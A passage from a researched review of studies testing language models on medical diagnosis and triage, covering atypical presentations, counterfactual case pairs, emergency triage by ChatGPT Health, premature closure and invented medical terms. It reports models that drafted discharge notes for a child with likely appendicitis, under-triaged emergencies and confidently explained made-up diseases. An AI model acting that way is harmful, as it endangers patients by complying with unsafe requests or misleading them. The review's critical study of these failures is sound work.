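GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in a case of ectopic pregnancy and second in a case of heart attack. It missed the diagnosis in a case of appendicitis and a case of aortic dissection, both in grade 4.

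The study's summary by grade gives four top-five successes in grade 1, but its case-by-case list gives five. The summary seems to leave out a patient with acute HIV infection, whose diagnosis GPT-4 ranked fifth. The list is probably right, because the overall total of 11 includes that patient.

Shikino and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference in top-five accuracy between grades 1 and 2 (9 of 15 cases) and grades 3 and 4 (2 of 10 cases), with p = 0.048. Their chi-squared test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable with so few cases. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives p ≈ 0.10. The difference is in the expected direction but could plausibly be due to chance.

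The study also had no typical cases for comparison. Shikino and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of case reports from another Japanese hospital and in its top five in 81%. Those patients had different diseases, so the gap between 81% and 44% doesn't measure how much atypical presentations reduce accuracy. Comparisons between the four grades have the same problem. Asthma is in grade 1 and acute leukemia in grade 4, and leukemia might have been harder for GPT-4 to diagnose even when it presents typically.

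The published cases included both the doctors' initial misdiagnosis of these patients and the final diagnosis, so GPT-4's 12% doesn't show that it did worse than a doctor would have. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the study is now mainly useful as an early attempt to grade atypicality.

### Changing one fact

Comparing two nearly identical cases avoids the problem that some diseases are harder to diagnose than others. To make a counterfactual pair, researchers change a small piece of evidence in a case so that the correct diagnosis changes, and leave the rest alone. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem has changed.

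The patients come from DDXPlus, a public dataset of computer-generated cases with a list of probable diagnoses for each. The team selected cases in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5%. A language model identified the detail that best distinguished the correct disease and replaced it with one from the competitor's profile. Three other models then judged the altered case, and the team kept the pair if at least two agreed that it pointed to the competing diagnosis.

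One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had one too, and the correct answer is another collapsed lung. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct answer is a pulmonary embolism.

Chen and colleagues define fixation as getting the first case right and then giving the same diagnosis for the altered one:

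fixation rate = pairs with the first diagnosis given both times ÷ pairs with the first case right

The model diagnoses each case separately, so it has no access to its earlier answer. A fixation rate of 50% means that the model gave the same diagnosis after the change in half of the cases it had originally diagnosed correctly.

Among the 15 language models, the rate ranged from 36.7% to 66.1%. The table divides the altered cases into three outcomes, counting only pairs in which the model got the first case right. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

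| Model | First case right | Same diagnosis on altered case (fixation) | Correct on altered case | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, trained for medicine | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

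A lower fixation rate doesn't always mean better diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, but both were right on about 29% of the altered cases. Claude more often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong.

GPT-5 also reviewed a sample of the errors, and people checked part of its work. In about 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning never mentioned the altered detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but gave it too little weight, and in 22% it explained the detail away. These figures describe the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

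The results don't clearly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models form stronger expectations and so overlook contrary evidence. Fixation had no consistent relationship with model size, and the selection of cases could produce some of the pattern. If a model favors one of two nearly tied diseases and ignores the distinguishing detail, it gets the first case right whenever that disease is the answer and then always fails the altered version. This would raise both its accuracy on first cases and its fixation rate.

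The near ties also help explain why GPT-5 got only 54% of the first cases right. If two diagnoses are almost equally probable, a good doctor will often choose the one the answer key counts as wrong. For example, the young man with chest pain has had a clot before, which makes an embolism more likely, but he also smokes and has a family history of collapsed lungs, so he could still have a collapsed lung. Doctors in an emergency department would order a scan or an X-ray before settling on either diagnosis.

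Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs on seven points, including plausibility and whether the edit was small enough. Chen and colleagues report that a pair had to satisfy all seven points to count as valid, and that 96.1% did. But only 94.3% passed one of the points, so the share passing all seven can't exceed 94.3%. Most pairs are probably plausible, but a plausible pair may still lack a single correct answer.

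### A system that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues also built a system called ECR-Agent around Qwen3 32B. It lists possible diagnoses, separately summarizes the patient's findings, and searches medical databases for evidence that would distinguish between the diagnoses. Each diagnosis gains points for findings that match it and loses points for findings that conflict with it and for expected findings that are absent. ECR-Agent also draws on 853 training cases from the same dataset, which it worked through in advance with feedback on its answers.

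ECR-Agent got 69% of the first cases right, compared with 40% for Qwen3 32B alone, and its fixation rate was 34%, compared with 43%. When it got the first case right, it also got the altered one right 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3 32B alone, so most of its improvement was on the first cases. Adding the training cases raised its accuracy on first cases from 55% to 69%, but did not make it more likely to get the altered case right when it got the first one right. The training cases may therefore have taught it the dataset's conventions.

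Deducting points for missing findings could make the correct diagnosis score too low in atypical patients. A heart attack would lose points if the patient had no chest pain, and too large a deduction would repeat the mistake in the calculation above. In the chest pain case, ECR-Agent counted the lack of imaging evidence against a collapsed lung, although the case didn't mention any imaging.

### Pairs written by clinicians

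*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of cases that came from three clinicians in obstetrics, gynecology and pediatrics rather than from a dataset and a language model. The cases are written in the patient's or parent's own voice. One begins with a ten-day-old baby who was delivered at 37 weeks by a traditional birth attendant and is refusing to eat. For the second version of each case, the clinicians changed as little as possible. They might replace a symptom, make it more severe, change its timing or a risk factor, or add another illness.

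Adewuyi and colleagues define fixation the same way as Chen and colleagues, and both teams call their main measure the Bias Trap Rate. But the measures differ because the MamaBench rate counts any wrong answer on the altered case, including a new wrong diagnosis.

| Model | First case right | Wrong on altered case, if first was right | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
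| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

On the same measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would both score about 71% on MedEinst. The much lower rates here may reflect newer models, clearer cases or both.

The MamaBench rate also includes ordinary mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 18% of the first cases wrong, so it would probably have got about 18% of any similar set wrong. Its MamaBench rate of 25.8% is only about 8 points higher, and GPT-5.4's is 3 points higher than its error rate on the first cases. The altered cases seem somewhat harder, but much of the rate could be unrelated to fixation.

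In the published counts, GPT-4o with the team's full retrieval system got the altered case right in 107 of the 167 pairs where it had got the first case right, and in 32 of the 50 where it had got the first case wrong. Both rates are 64%. If a strong association with the first diagnosis were causing the errors, GPT-4o should have done worse on the altered case when it had got the first one right. That effect could be hidden, because a model that knows a topic well tends to get both cases right, but there is no sign in these counts that fixation was common. Reporting how often each model repeated its first diagnosis on the altered case would settle the question.

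Adewuyi and colleagues tried to remedy the problem with the retrieval system. Ordinary retrieval tends to fetch the same passages for both versions of a case because their texts are so similar. The team had a language model list the clinical facts in each case, checked whether the fetched passages covered every fact, and searched again for any that were missing. They also instructed the diagnosing model to consider all the clinical details, among other things. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%.

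That is about ten fewer failures, 36 instead of 46, and the team reports no test of statistical significance. The instructions came from a study of 113 earlier failures. If those failures were on MamaBench, the instructions had an advantage on this test that they wouldn't have elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 also graded all the answers, including those of a related model.

### Altered cases and atypical patients

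In these pairs, the disease changes along with the signs, so they test something slightly different from atypical presentation. The second version may even be a typical case of the new disease, as with the young man who has had a deep vein clot and now has sharp chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen.

The MedEinst pairs are still relevant here because they test whether one important fact can outweigh a misleading story. A doctor may miss a heart attack in a woman with nausea because the rest of her story sounds like a stomach infection, and a model that often fails on the pairs would probably miss some atypical patients too. But a model might do well on the pairs and still rule out heart attacks too quickly when there is no chest pain, because the altered cases contain a positive clue to the new disease, while many atypical patients lack the clue that doctors expect.

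A test of atypical presentations could keep the disease the same and remove one of its usual symptoms. Researchers could start with a patient who has chest pain and a blood test that shows heart damage, then remove only the pain. The diagnosis would still be a heart attack, so a change in the model's answer would be a mistake. Removing the test result as well would make the case ambiguous, and a fair answer key would have to accept either a list of possible diagnoses or a request for the missing test.

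### Published case reports

For *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) collected 3,562 case reports published between 2012 and 2020 about real patients with unusual illnesses. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove the final diagnosis and everything that happened after it, then asked 13 models to name the disease. With four answer choices, GPT-4o scored highest, at 87.9%.

We can't tell from that score how well GPT-4o handles atypical presentations, because the collection mixes them with rare diseases and unexpected responses to treatment, and Perets and colleagues don't score the groups separately. There is also no matching set of typical cases for comparison.

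Some of the questions are easier than the cases they come from. Software picked the wrong choices from a standard list of diagnosis codes by finding disease names similar in meaning to the correct one. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder, two of the three wrong choices were conditions of the right eye, which a model could reject if the patient's eyes were healthy. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 81%.

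Without the answer choices, GPT-4o scored 76.4 on a scale that measures how close its diagnosis was in meaning to the correct one. On the same scale, the wrong answer choices averaged 68 to 70 when compared with the correct diagnoses. A score in the seventies may therefore mean that a model named the right disease or only a related one, and there is no simple way to convert it into a percentage of correct diagnoses.

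Perets and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on these reports, which had been freely available online for years. This makes it hard to interpret GPT-4o's 76.8% accuracy when it was given only the first fifth of each report. The model could have made good use of early symptoms, ruled out weak answer choices, or recognized reports from its training. Repeating the test with reports published after its training ended would help separate these explanations. If accuracy from the first fifth fell sharply on the new reports, memory would probably explain much of the original score.

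Some reports may also have revealed the diagnosis. In a first check, 5 of 35 still named it. After another round of cleaning, none of 35 did, but a sample that small can't rule out that as many as 8% of the reports still name it.

A wrong diagnosis can be reasonable when a disease's typical signs are missing, as in one of GPT-4o's errors. A 48-year-old woman in Thailand had kidney damage from lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Tests had found a parasite in her urine three times, and GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed a parasitic infection. A rheumatologist who reviewed the case said he would have expected a diagnosis related to lupus until the parasite kept appearing. He said the diagnosis was unclear because she had no other lupus symptoms, and that the infection could explain many of the findings.

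### Unusual anatomy in images

The clearest comparison between typical and atypical cases comes from images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that accept images on 100 pictures of typical anatomy and 100 matched pictures of rare variants. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand had or which side of the body the heart pointed to. Mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on the variants.

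GPT-5 scored highest of the models on the anatomical variants, with 43.9%, compared with 79.9% on typical anatomy. Three medical students averaged 83.0% on the variants and 91.2% on typical anatomy, so the variants were a little harder for people, but that difference is far too small to explain the models' drop.

The errors closely matched typical anatomy. In 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one, models answered that there were two. Telling models that the anatomy might be unusual improved most of those tested by 4 to 14 points, but extra reasoning made little difference. In one family of models, accuracy on anatomical variants was 25.0% for the model with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% for the one with 235 billion.

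These results show that expectations can override plainly visible evidence, but not how often this happens with text. With a note that says "single fused kidney", for example, the model wouldn't have to find the kidney in a scan before counting it.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently it told people to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

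The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results or examination findings. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

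The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also reports a separate analysis of four textbook emergencies. The table uses the breakdown in the paper's supplement.

| Emergency | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
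|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the overall failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because six scenarios are too few and the 16 runs of each vary the same patient. The contrast between the textbook emergencies and the other two is more informative. Ramaswamy told Medical Economics that the chatbot struggled when "the danger is not immediately obvious".

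These patients were not atypical in the usual sense. The man with asthma was wheezing and had used his inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health recognized his asthma but misjudged how dangerous the attack was. In several explanations, it noted that he could still speak in full sentences and wasn't straining his neck muscles to breathe, although his test results showed that carbon dioxide was starting to build up in his blood. If those explanations reflect how it reached its answers, it treated the absence of late, obvious signs of danger as more reassuring than it was, much as a model does when it rules out a heart attack because there is no chest pain.

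Test results sometimes seemed to make this worse. ChatGPT Health sent every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department when given only the symptoms. With blood tests as well, it under-triaged 5 of 16, and in some explanations it described the normal potassium and creatinine results as reassuring. But the effect on the two emergencies together was not statistically significant, and test results improved accuracy across all the clear-cut scenarios from 54.6% to 77.9%.

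### OpenAI's reply and a second test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt did differ from an ordinary conversation in requiring ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format leaves out the more conditional advice it might otherwise give. They also argue that real users would describe their symptoms less completely, which would probably make its advice worse.

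*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluation format affected triage results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where the team works, so they gave the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each case, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They also had a language model rewrite the cases as messages a patient might send, meant to keep the facts the same. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content.

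| Format | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's message, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

Letting the models answer freely tripled the apparent rate of under-triage, the opposite of what OpenAI's criticism would suggest. Part of the increase comes from the scale, which has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "go now". Every free answer that counted as under-triage had recommended care on the same day, which the judges assigned to the lower level. Many of the free answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, which a one-letter answer can't express.

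An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result with a different asthma case, which a language model wrote under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 runs when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. No single correction for format would therefore work across models and cases.

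With the original prompt, the six models made emergency errors on only one case, the asthma attack described by symptoms alone, which they under-triaged in 8 of 12 runs. When they also had the test results, they sent the man to the emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 runs. The Mount Sinai team's records indicate that ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain the difference. The symptoms-only case seems hard for stronger models too, at least when they have to choose a lettered answer. It may also be the case where doctors could most reasonably disagree about whether the patient should go to an emergency department or see another doctor that day.

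### Varying wording and typicality together

None of these studies varies wording and typicality independently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the wording but kept the clinical facts the same, as Alkaeed and colleagues did with exam questions. Mayer and colleagues changed the anatomy but not the questions. Shikino and colleagues graded typicality but left the wording of each case as the journal printed it.

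Testing both would require typical and atypical cases of the same disease, each written once in hospital shorthand and once in full sentences. These invented results show why all four combinations are necessary.

| | Full sentences | Hospital shorthand | Loss from shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical signs** | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| **Atypical signs** | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

Testing shorthand only on typical patients would show a loss of 4 points, which researchers might dismiss as minor, and testing atypical patients only in full sentences would show a loss of 17. Even together, these results would not predict the 55% accuracy for atypical patients whose doctors write in shorthand, because subtracting both losses from the baseline gives 71%. It is unknown whether real models show such an interaction, but it seems plausible, since a model that misreads one abbreviation in a typical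 case can use other signs, while an atypical case may contain only one useful clue.

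## Answering when the information is insufficient

A model that can't interpret an abbreviation, or has too few signs to tell two diseases apart, may do no harm if its reply makes that clear, but answering anyway is dangerous. A wrong expansion of "HKS" reads as smoothly as a right one, so a doctor can't tell which answers are guesses, and a colleague may later copy a guess from the record as if it were a fact. Doctors also make the mistake of settling on an answer before they have enough information, which they call premature closure.

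Pretraining pushes models toward guessing, and so does later training, which rewards replies that people find helpful. A study led by researchers at Mass General Brigham found that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, even when they had the information to do so. The researchers attribute this to excessive helpfulness. Exam-style tests don't discourage guessing, because a blank answer scores nothing and a blind guess among four choices is right a quarter of the time.

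### Asking, listing, referring and declining

Suppose someone writes only "I've been dizzy since this morning." The cause could be an inner-ear problem, low blood pressure, a new medicine, an irregular heartbeat or a stroke. The best reply depends on what else the model knows and who is asking.

| Situation | Safer response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person can reply and has mentioned no danger signs | Ask about speech, vision, strength, fainting and medicines | The answers could change the advice, and asking takes a minute |
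| The person also has slurred speech or a weak arm | Refer them to emergency care immediately | These are signs of a stroke, and more questions would delay treatment |
| A doctor wants ideas before examining the patient | List the possible causes, including the dangerous ones | The doctor can use an examination and tests to choose between them |
| A program requires a single diagnosis for the record | Abstain, and state what is missing | Any one diagnosis would be a guess |

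A single reply can also combine these responses, for example by asking two questions and naming the signs that would make the dizziness an emergency.

Suppose that 3 of every 100 people who send this message are having a stroke (an invented figure). A reply that attributes the dizziness to the inner ear and recommends rest might suit most of the 100, but it would keep all three stroke patients at home. Sending everyone to the emergency department would catch all three but lead to 97 unnecessary visits. Asking about speech, vision and strength would add one message per person and probably find some of the three. It wouldn't find them all, because a stroke can cause dizziness without affecting speech, vision or strength.

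### Exam questions with no correct choice

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured how often five models answered when they should have abstained. The first part of the study used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a set from medical schools across Africa, with the correct option removed from half of the questions in each set. The models weren't told which questions had been changed. The instructions allowed them to abstain, and the answer form had a field for it.

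The team ran every question twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a safety prompt that told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA, basic prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, basic prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
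| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem. Exam questions nearly always have a correct choice, so training on thousands of them could lead a model to answer as if one exists. Removing the best option can also leave a defensible one, especially when the question asks what to do next. Handler and colleagues did not give the test to doctors, so we don't know how many of them would also have chosen an option.

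Most of the test questions also differ from a vague complaint because they contain enough information to reach a diagnosis and lack only the correct option. A model that fails to reject the listed options may still be able to notice that a patient's story is incomplete. Rejecting the options matters in practice, though, because a program that fills in a hospital registry often has to choose from a fixed set of codes, and sometimes none of them fits.

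### Vague questions and unsafe requests

The second part of the study had no answer choices. Handler and colleagues selected 861 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection with scoring criteria written by physicians. They added 191 messages from a related test, HealthBench Professional, that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. A language model judged whether each reply showed premature closure.

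| Model | HealthBench, basic prompt | HealthBench, safety prompt | Provocative messages, basic prompt | Provocative messages, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The models' premature closure rate on HealthBench averages 30% with the basic prompt, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. In 250 of the 861 conversations, the user had given enough information, so a direct answer couldn't count as premature closure. Excluding those raises the average to about 42%. Among the rest, the rate averaged 81% on 181 questions that lacked information but seemed low-risk, and 19% on 180 that lacked information and might be urgent.

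Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to explicit signs of danger but not to missing information. That would be bad for patients with atypical symptoms, since a question about a heart attack that causes only nausea and exhaustion could easily seem low-risk. However, the two groups of questions had different standards. A reply to an urgent question passed if it referred the patient to suitable care, while a reply to a low-risk question failed if it answered without seeking clarification. This difference may explain some of the gap between 19% and 81%.

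One low-risk question came from a patient with recurrent hand tremors. With the basic prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. This reply scored only 0.08 out of 1 under the physicians' criteria, although listing alternatives is a reasonable response to uncertainty and some doctors might have accepted it. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned the causes briefly, emphasized seeing a doctor and explained when to seek emergency care, and its reply scored 0.75.

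The basic prompt may also have raised the rates, because it asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", and models that answered directly were partly following that instruction.

The average of 78% for the provocative messages is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because physicians designed the messages to make models fail. One message described a five-year-old with fever, sharp pain in the lower right of the abdomen and several positive signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. The models had plenty of information in this case and needed to reject the plan. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

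The models ranked very differently across these tests. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an option when none was correct and the least likely to go along with a provocative message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions and second worst on HealthBench. Premature closure therefore doesn't look like a single trait that one test could measure.

GPT-5.4 was the main judge of the replies, including its own, and it scored highest on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same replies as a check. The two models agreed fairly well (0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement), but no panel of doctors reviewed their judgments.

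### What a safety prompt costs

A model could avoid premature closure entirely by refusing every question, so evaluating a safety prompt requires weighing its benefits against the needless refusals it causes. On exam questions that still had a correct option, accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point for four of the models and by more for Grok 3. Grok 3 also had the largest drop in false answers, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, so it seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general.

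The other four models gave false answers on 17.6 points fewer of the unanswerable questions, averaged over both question sets. Whether that is worth a point of accuracy depends on u, the share of questions that have no correct option. If a false answer and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the prompt helps when

17.6 × u > 1.0 × (1 − u)

This is true when u, the share of questions with no correct option, is above about 5% (one in 19). If a false answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one in 180. In the experiment that share was half, far above either threshold, but in an ordinary exam it would be below both.

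The HealthBench results show almost no drawback. When the user had given enough information, the models asked for clarification or referred the user elsewhere in an average of 3.5% of replies with either prompt. The benefit was also smaller, at 4 to 8 points overall, but it was larger for some models on urgent questions. On those questions, Grok 3's rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 12.3% to 4.5%.

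The prompt's wording may partly explain why the improvement was modest. For open-ended questions, it instructed models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and otherwise to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It did not instruct them to ask a question, although that was the right response in the low-risk cases. Adding that instruction might work better, but it could also lead models to ask more needless questions.

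The exam prompt also included the claim that "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but someone with slurred speech and a weak arm could miss their chance of treatment if a model withheld judgment.

### Twenty-one models on staged cases

A doctor usually begins with a few symptoms and gets test results later. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested models in that order on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models had to list diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis), then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment, all in the same conversation.

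The study, published in April, found a failure rate that often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis. The questions asked for all the answers that applied, and a model failed if it left out one correct disease or included one wrong one, even if it listed the patient's actual disease. The result drew wide attention, but the paper doesn't support Business Standard's report that chatbots had "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases".

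Partial credit makes the results look much better. Peter Attia, a physician who reviewed the paper on his website, puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at about 75%. An invented example shows how the same answers could produce both figures. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all six right is

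0.75^6 ≈ 18%

so it would fail 82% of the time.

All-or-nothing scoring probably also accounts for some of the gap in failure rates between the early and late stages. Business Standard reported failure rates below 40% for the final diagnosis. In the statistical analysis by Rao and colleagues, accuracy was about 21 points higher on final diagnosis than on differential diagnosis, a much smaller gap than the one in failure rates. Final diagnosis is also easier because it usually has one correct answer, while a differential has several, and because the model has the examination findings and test results by then.

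Mass General Brigham, where many of the researchers work, announced that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the models would have ordered the right tests. The cases are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' pretraining data.

Rao and colleagues argue that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where doctors would keep several possibilities open. This may be true, but the failure rate can't show it, because a list fails whether it has one disease too many or one too few, and only a missing disease is a sign of premature closure. Counting missing and extra diseases separately would show which mistake is more common. The study also didn't compare the models with doctors, so it can't show that doctors would have produced better lists.

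The team proposes a new overall score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do well at every stage. It plots a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and compares the area with that of a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies, in order around the pentagon, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with the same accuracy at every stage therefore scores the square of that accuracy. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and squaring those figures gives 0.66 and 0.81. The published scores range from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring thus accounts for most of the wider spread between models, and the new score ranks them almost exactly as plain accuracy does (rank correlation 0.98).

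The results may also understate what the models could do, because the team left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search. The 21 models included GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but none of the leading models released later in 2026.

### Invented diseases and tests

When a model correctly explains a rare term, it is hard to tell whether it knew the meaning or guessed. An invented term removes that doubt because any confident explanation of it must be wrong. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or disease, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". HealthDay reports that one reply described the fictitious Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes poor absorption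 of food and diarrhea.

Six models repeated or elaborated on an invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

Newer models don't necessarily do better without a warning. When researchers reran the test with GPT-5, it accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had. With a warning, the rate fell to under 8%. GPT-5 therefore seems able to spot most of the invented details but often doesn't flag them without a warning.

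*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, September 2026) suggests that the problem persists in some later models. Allaf and Ozcan asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a nonexistent brand of braces listed among real ones. With no warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some uncertainty in 42.2% of its replies to those 45 questions, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 8.9%.

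However, a model can express uncertainty without recognizing that something is invented. Software searched the replies for 36 patterns of cautious wording, so a vague "may" could count in a model's favor, while a flat statement that the product doesn't exist might not. Allaf and Ozcan also judged that 26.7% of all replies to the 45 questions with an invented element contained something that could change a patient's treatment, compared with 1.8% for the other 55. Some of that difference comes from their rules, which allowed the main category, invented treatment protocols, only for questions with an invented element.

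Doctors don't normally put fictitious medical tests in their notes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes the experiment by Omar and colleagues as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. But a misspelled drug name or one department's private abbreviation could cause much the same problem, because it too could look like a medical term and be new to the model. The rates with invented terms show what a model might do with an unfamiliar term, but they don't measure how often one will appear in practice.

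These tests also don't measure how often models reject real terms. A model trained to reject unfamiliar terms might dismiss "HKS" as an error, or tell a patient with a very rare disease that the disease doesn't exist. A fairer test would mix invented terms with real ones of very low exposure and report how often a model accepts the invented terms and rejects the real ones. A warning prompt that reduced false explanations from 66% to 44% would be much less useful if it also made the model reject a third of the real terms.

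Bixonimania differs because the invented disease had a published literature. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up this eye condition and blamed it on computer screens. In 2024 they uploaded two fake studies about it to a preprint server, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT could then suggest bixonimania to people who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The fake studies also fooled three researchers in India, who cited them in an article that a journal later retracted, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

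A model that explains "serum neurostatin" has no information about the term, while one that explains bixonimania may be repeating claims from its training text or a web search. Telling a model to admit when it lacks information might not help with bixonimania, because it would have two apparently scientific sources.

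## How average accuracy hides dangerous errors

A benchmark score counts every wrong answer equally, so misnaming a harmless rash lowers it as much as sending home a patient with a torn aorta. Common cases also make up most of the questions, so they largely determine the score. As a result, the average can rise while the model gets worse at the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

### The average as a weighted sum

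A slice is a subset of test cases that share a property, such as a rare term or a particular disease. If every case belongs to exactly one slice, overall accuracy is

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where w is a slice's share of all cases and a is the model's accuracy on that slice.

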